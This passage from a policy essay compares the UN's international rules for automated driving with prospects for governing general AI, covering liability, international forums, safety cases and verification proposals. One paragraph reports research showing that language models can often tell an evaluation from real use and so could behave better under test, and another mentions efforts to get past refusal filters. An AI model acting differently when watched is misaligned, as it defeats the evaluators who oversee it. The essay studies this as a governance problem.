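The biggest gap is in compensation. Before driving was automated, crash victims could already claim from the vehicle's keeper, who was insured. No country requires comparable insurance for general AI. If a small German firm uses an AI agent that deletes its customer database, it has to rely on its contract with the provider, which probably limits the damages. The EU's new product liability rules won't help, because they compensate private individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes.

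One habit does carry over from automated driving to AI. Governments pass laws before the technical rules those laws depend on exist. Germany passed its Level 3 law years before the international standard it needed, and the EU has now delayed its high-risk AI duties for much the same reason. No vehicle has yet been sold under South Korea's Level 4 law, and the country's AI law began with a year without penalties. In both fields, a law's date is therefore a poor guide to when it takes practical effect.

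### The forums now at work

No existing AI forum matches WP.29 in combining participation by rival states, the power to write technical requirements, and national authorities that will apply them.

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance between governments. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can set requirements for developers, and both deal only with civilian AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, a month after it had backed the draft vehicle rules as a co-chair of the working group.

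The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States and Japan have signed it. South Korea and China did not take part in the negotiations. The treaty commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI, but lets each government choose how. It contains no technical tests and does not cover national defence.

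The engineers are in the network of AI safety institutes, which Japan, South Korea, the EU, the United States and six other members founded in November 2024. The institutes are public bodies that test advanced models, and they have run joint exercises to see whether different teams get the same result from the same test. South Korea also opened its institute in November 2024, more than a year before the law that provided for it took effect, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. China isn't a member of the network. The institutes have no power to approve a model or keep one off the market.

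### The argument from cars to AI

One reason for optimism about common AI rules is that China and the United States both helped lead the work on the UN driving text and voted for it, although both regard the technology as strategic. Their votes are evidence that the two can agree on at least some AI safety rules.

The votes were easy to cast, however, because the global regulation doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. The votes show that rivals can agree on wording, but China's standard, which covers the same core requirements, is better evidence that one of them will turn that wording into law.

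Frontier AI companies have adopted tools much like the UN text's safety management system and safety case, partly by choice. Several publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Signatories to the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to produce such a framework and a written report on each of the riskiest models. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer could argue that an advanced model won't cause a catastrophe. The developer might show that the model is unable to cause one, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could.

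Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It could test whether novices with the model get further than novices with a search engine. If they do, the developer has to show that its filters refuse such requests, and that skilled testers who spent a month trying couldn't get past them. A robotaxi maker can argue in the same way that its vehicle will avoid a child stepping out between parked cars, and in both cases an assessor can challenge each step of the argument.

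But good test results for AI may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model, unlike a braking system, could recognise a test and behave better during it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. A common format for safety cases would still help authorities compare arguments, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

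The optimists' third point is that the UN text needed no agreement on liability. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues compared the EU, the United States and China in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*. They found some common elements, such as manufacturers' responsibility for defects and motor insurance as the first source of compensation, but the details differed considerably. The safety negotiations went ahead despite these differences. Similarly, the EU passed the AI Act and then dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

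This point is right about the negotiations but understates the problem for victims. Drafters in Geneva could leave out compensation because national insurance law had dealt with most of it decades earlier. A safety agreement for general AI would not make it any easier for the firm with the deleted database to get compensation.

### Six objections, and how far the replies go

WP.29 had decades of practice, a staff, two treaties and delegates who knew each other before anyone proposed automated driving. General AI has no such body. Its nearest equivalent is the joint committee on AI of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which includes all four countries and the United States. The committee published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud business, which has an obvious interest in gentle rules, praised South Korea's gentle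 first year and called for regulation based on international standards, as reported by 심 (2026) in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Governments can refer to the committee's standards but don't have to use them, and a voluntary standard for managing AI is far from a test that a dangerous model would fail, so the committee only partly fills the gap.

The objection about operating conditions is more fundamental. A car's maker can limit its system to dry motorways and test it there, but a general model is sold because it can be used for tasks nobody has listed. A competent and careful human also cannot serve as the standard for a system that talks to millions of people at once, because no human does that.

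The usual reply is to regulate uses, as the EU's high-risk tier does. This can work for a hospital that uses a model only to sort X-rays, which has something like operating conditions and can use radiologists as the benchmark. But it doesn't cover the risks of the model itself, such as its help with a cyberattack. A regulator can assess that risk by comparing what an attacker could do with and without the model, as in the biological weapon example. The comparison provides a benchmark of a sort, and the benchmark in the vehicle text has no number either. But a test for one danger doesn't reveal dangers that nobody thought of, whereas limiting a car's speed or where it can drive would contain most of its unforeseen dangers.

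When a shuttle hits a cyclist, the harm is local and visible. The police arrive, and the country that allowed the shuttle deals with the result. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital may come from another continent, and investigators may never learn that a model was involved, so monitoring after release is much weaker. But harm that crosses borders also gives governments a better reason to cooperate than they had with cars. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) links Japan's plan to work more closely with foreign agencies and developers to advanced models that could be used in cyberattacks. Ships and aircraft got global safety rules early because they carry their risks across borders. On balance, cross-border harm supports common rules for AI, though it makes them harder to enforce.

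**Exporters gain from mutual recognition** in the car industry, which is why manufacturers spent years in the working group. An AI company in San Francisco can sell in South Korea without an approval, so there is nothing to recognise and no saving to make. That could change as legal duties accumulate. A developer whose model passes both the EU and South Korean thresholds would have safety duties in both places, and California has a frontier AI law that also starts at 10^26 operations. Three sets of similar paperwork would be a nuisance but much cheaper than re-engineering a headlamp for each market, so commercial pressure for mutual recognition will probably stay weaker than it was for cars unless countries start to require approval before release.

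The military objection is the hardest to answer. Armies use cars, but no country's defence depends on stopping a rival from building safe robotaxis. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China because it wants to slow Chinese AI, and a treaty requiring both countries to open their models to inspection would cover what each most wants to hide. International rules could exclude military uses, as those for civil aviation do, but this would be harder for AI because the same trained model can serve a bank and an army, while the military and civilian versions of an aircraft are different machines.

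A better reply is that rivals can evidently agree on what a safe system is while refusing to buy each other's. In January 2025 the United States barred Chinese connectivity and automated driving software from its car market on national security grounds, starting with model year 2027. Seventeen months later, the United States and China voted for the same safety text. This supports a common safety standard for AI that gives nobody access to a market or a model, but it offers little hope for an agreement that depends on inspecting the other side.

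The last issue is **speed**. WP.29 needed about ten years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (2026) found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, the length would grow almost fourfold between the vote on Regulation No. 185 in June 2026 and its expected start in January 2027, and about twentyfold during the EU's 16-month postponement.

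One reply is that rules about process go out of date more slowly than rules based on numbers. The cut-in formula of Regulation No. 157 was useless for city streets, but a duty to find hazards and argue that they are under control still makes sense when the system improves. Interpretation can also change faster than law. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, workshops and working group meetings on the UN text in October 2026 led within weeks to a revised guidance document that, among other changes, lets a driving system combine what its sensors detect with map data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took less than a year to draft. These points don't fully answer the objection, because authorities still need people who can judge a safety case, and a process rule gives them little guidance when the hazards themselves are new each year.

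### What aviation, shipping and vehicles have to offer

The best-known proposal to borrow an existing regulatory model is *International Governance of Civilian AI* by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023). It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. The organisation would check whether a country's regulator enforces agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

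| | What the international system checks | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle approvals | The vehicle model | The national authority the maker applies to | Another country can halt sales and notify that authority |
| Aviation | The country's safety oversight | The UN's aviation agency, and some countries separately | Other countries can restrict its airlines |
| Shipping | The ship, and the country whose flag it flies | Flag country, inspectors in foreign ports, and audits by the UN's shipping agency | A port can detain the ship |
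| Trager and colleagues' proposal | The country's AI oversight | A new international organisation | Loss of trade and chips |

Aviation shows how the sanction can work. In May 2021 the American aviation authority decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating. The restriction put pressure on the regulator through airlines that wanted to grow.

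Checking regulators would also guard against lenient approval authorities, a weakness of the vehicle system. For AI, it would also mean that foreign inspectors wouldn't have to see the model. But a country could pass the audit on paper and quietly exempt its favourite company. In shipping, port inspections catch ships whose flag countries are careless. AI models don't pass through ports, so checking one from outside requires access to the model or to the data centre.

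Later work has focused on that gap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check whether a country is following rules on large-scale AI. Some use security features in chips or in devices attached to chips, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They conclude that verification could eventually work, but much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that the safety institutes oversee audits of models above a compute threshold, with authority to halt development, which is much more than governments have let the institutes do.

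In *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer overlapping networks of governments, standards bodies and experts to a central body, because networks can adjust more quickly. At the United Nations in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further and rejected central international control of AI.

The 2023 proposal also relies on chip restrictions to push countries towards certification, which would work only if certification ended the restrictions. Nobody has offered this. American controls are aimed at a particular rival, and no safety audit would lift them. Without such an offer, the most realistic part of the aviation model to copy is the audit alone, in which regulators examine each other's AI oversight and publish what they find. WP.29's workshops on the UN text are a modest version of this, and the safety institutes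 could copy them without a treaty.

### What four cases can support

This comparison covers four countries, but their common safety text counts as only one case because the same forum produced it for all of them. One success is weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed, since it could happen even if only 5 per cent of attempts to write common AI safety rules worked. The four countries were also likely to succeed because, as car exporters, they had a motive to agree.

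The record supports some narrower conclusions. China agreed on safety requirements for one kind of AI despite its rivalry with the United States. Countries can share technical requirements and still control who operates on their territory, so governments don't have to give up that control before agreeing on common rules. Common safety rules can acceptably leave compensation to national law if insurance already protects victims, but it doesn't protect victims of general AI.

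The record can't show that the same approach would contain the worst risks of general AI, because none of the four countries has had to apply a safety case to a system that might behave differently when tested than in use, or to admit inspectors to a laboratory that also works for its army.

If the reading in this section is right, three things should happen:

1. By the end of 2028, at least two of the four jurisdictions will refer to the same international standard on AI risk management or safety cases in official rules or guidance for advanced models, but none will accept another's assessment in place of its own.
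2. When the Commission next revises the EU's Level 4 approval rules, it will meet the AI Act's requirements mainly through the safety management system and safety case that the UN text already demands, and won't add a separate AI assessment.
3. No agreement that binds both China and the United States to safety requirements for general-purpose models will take effect before 2030.

The third prediction is the most likely to fail, because a serious cross-border incident could change what both governments will accept. If it fails without such an incident, the vehicle record was a better guide to AI than the objections imply.
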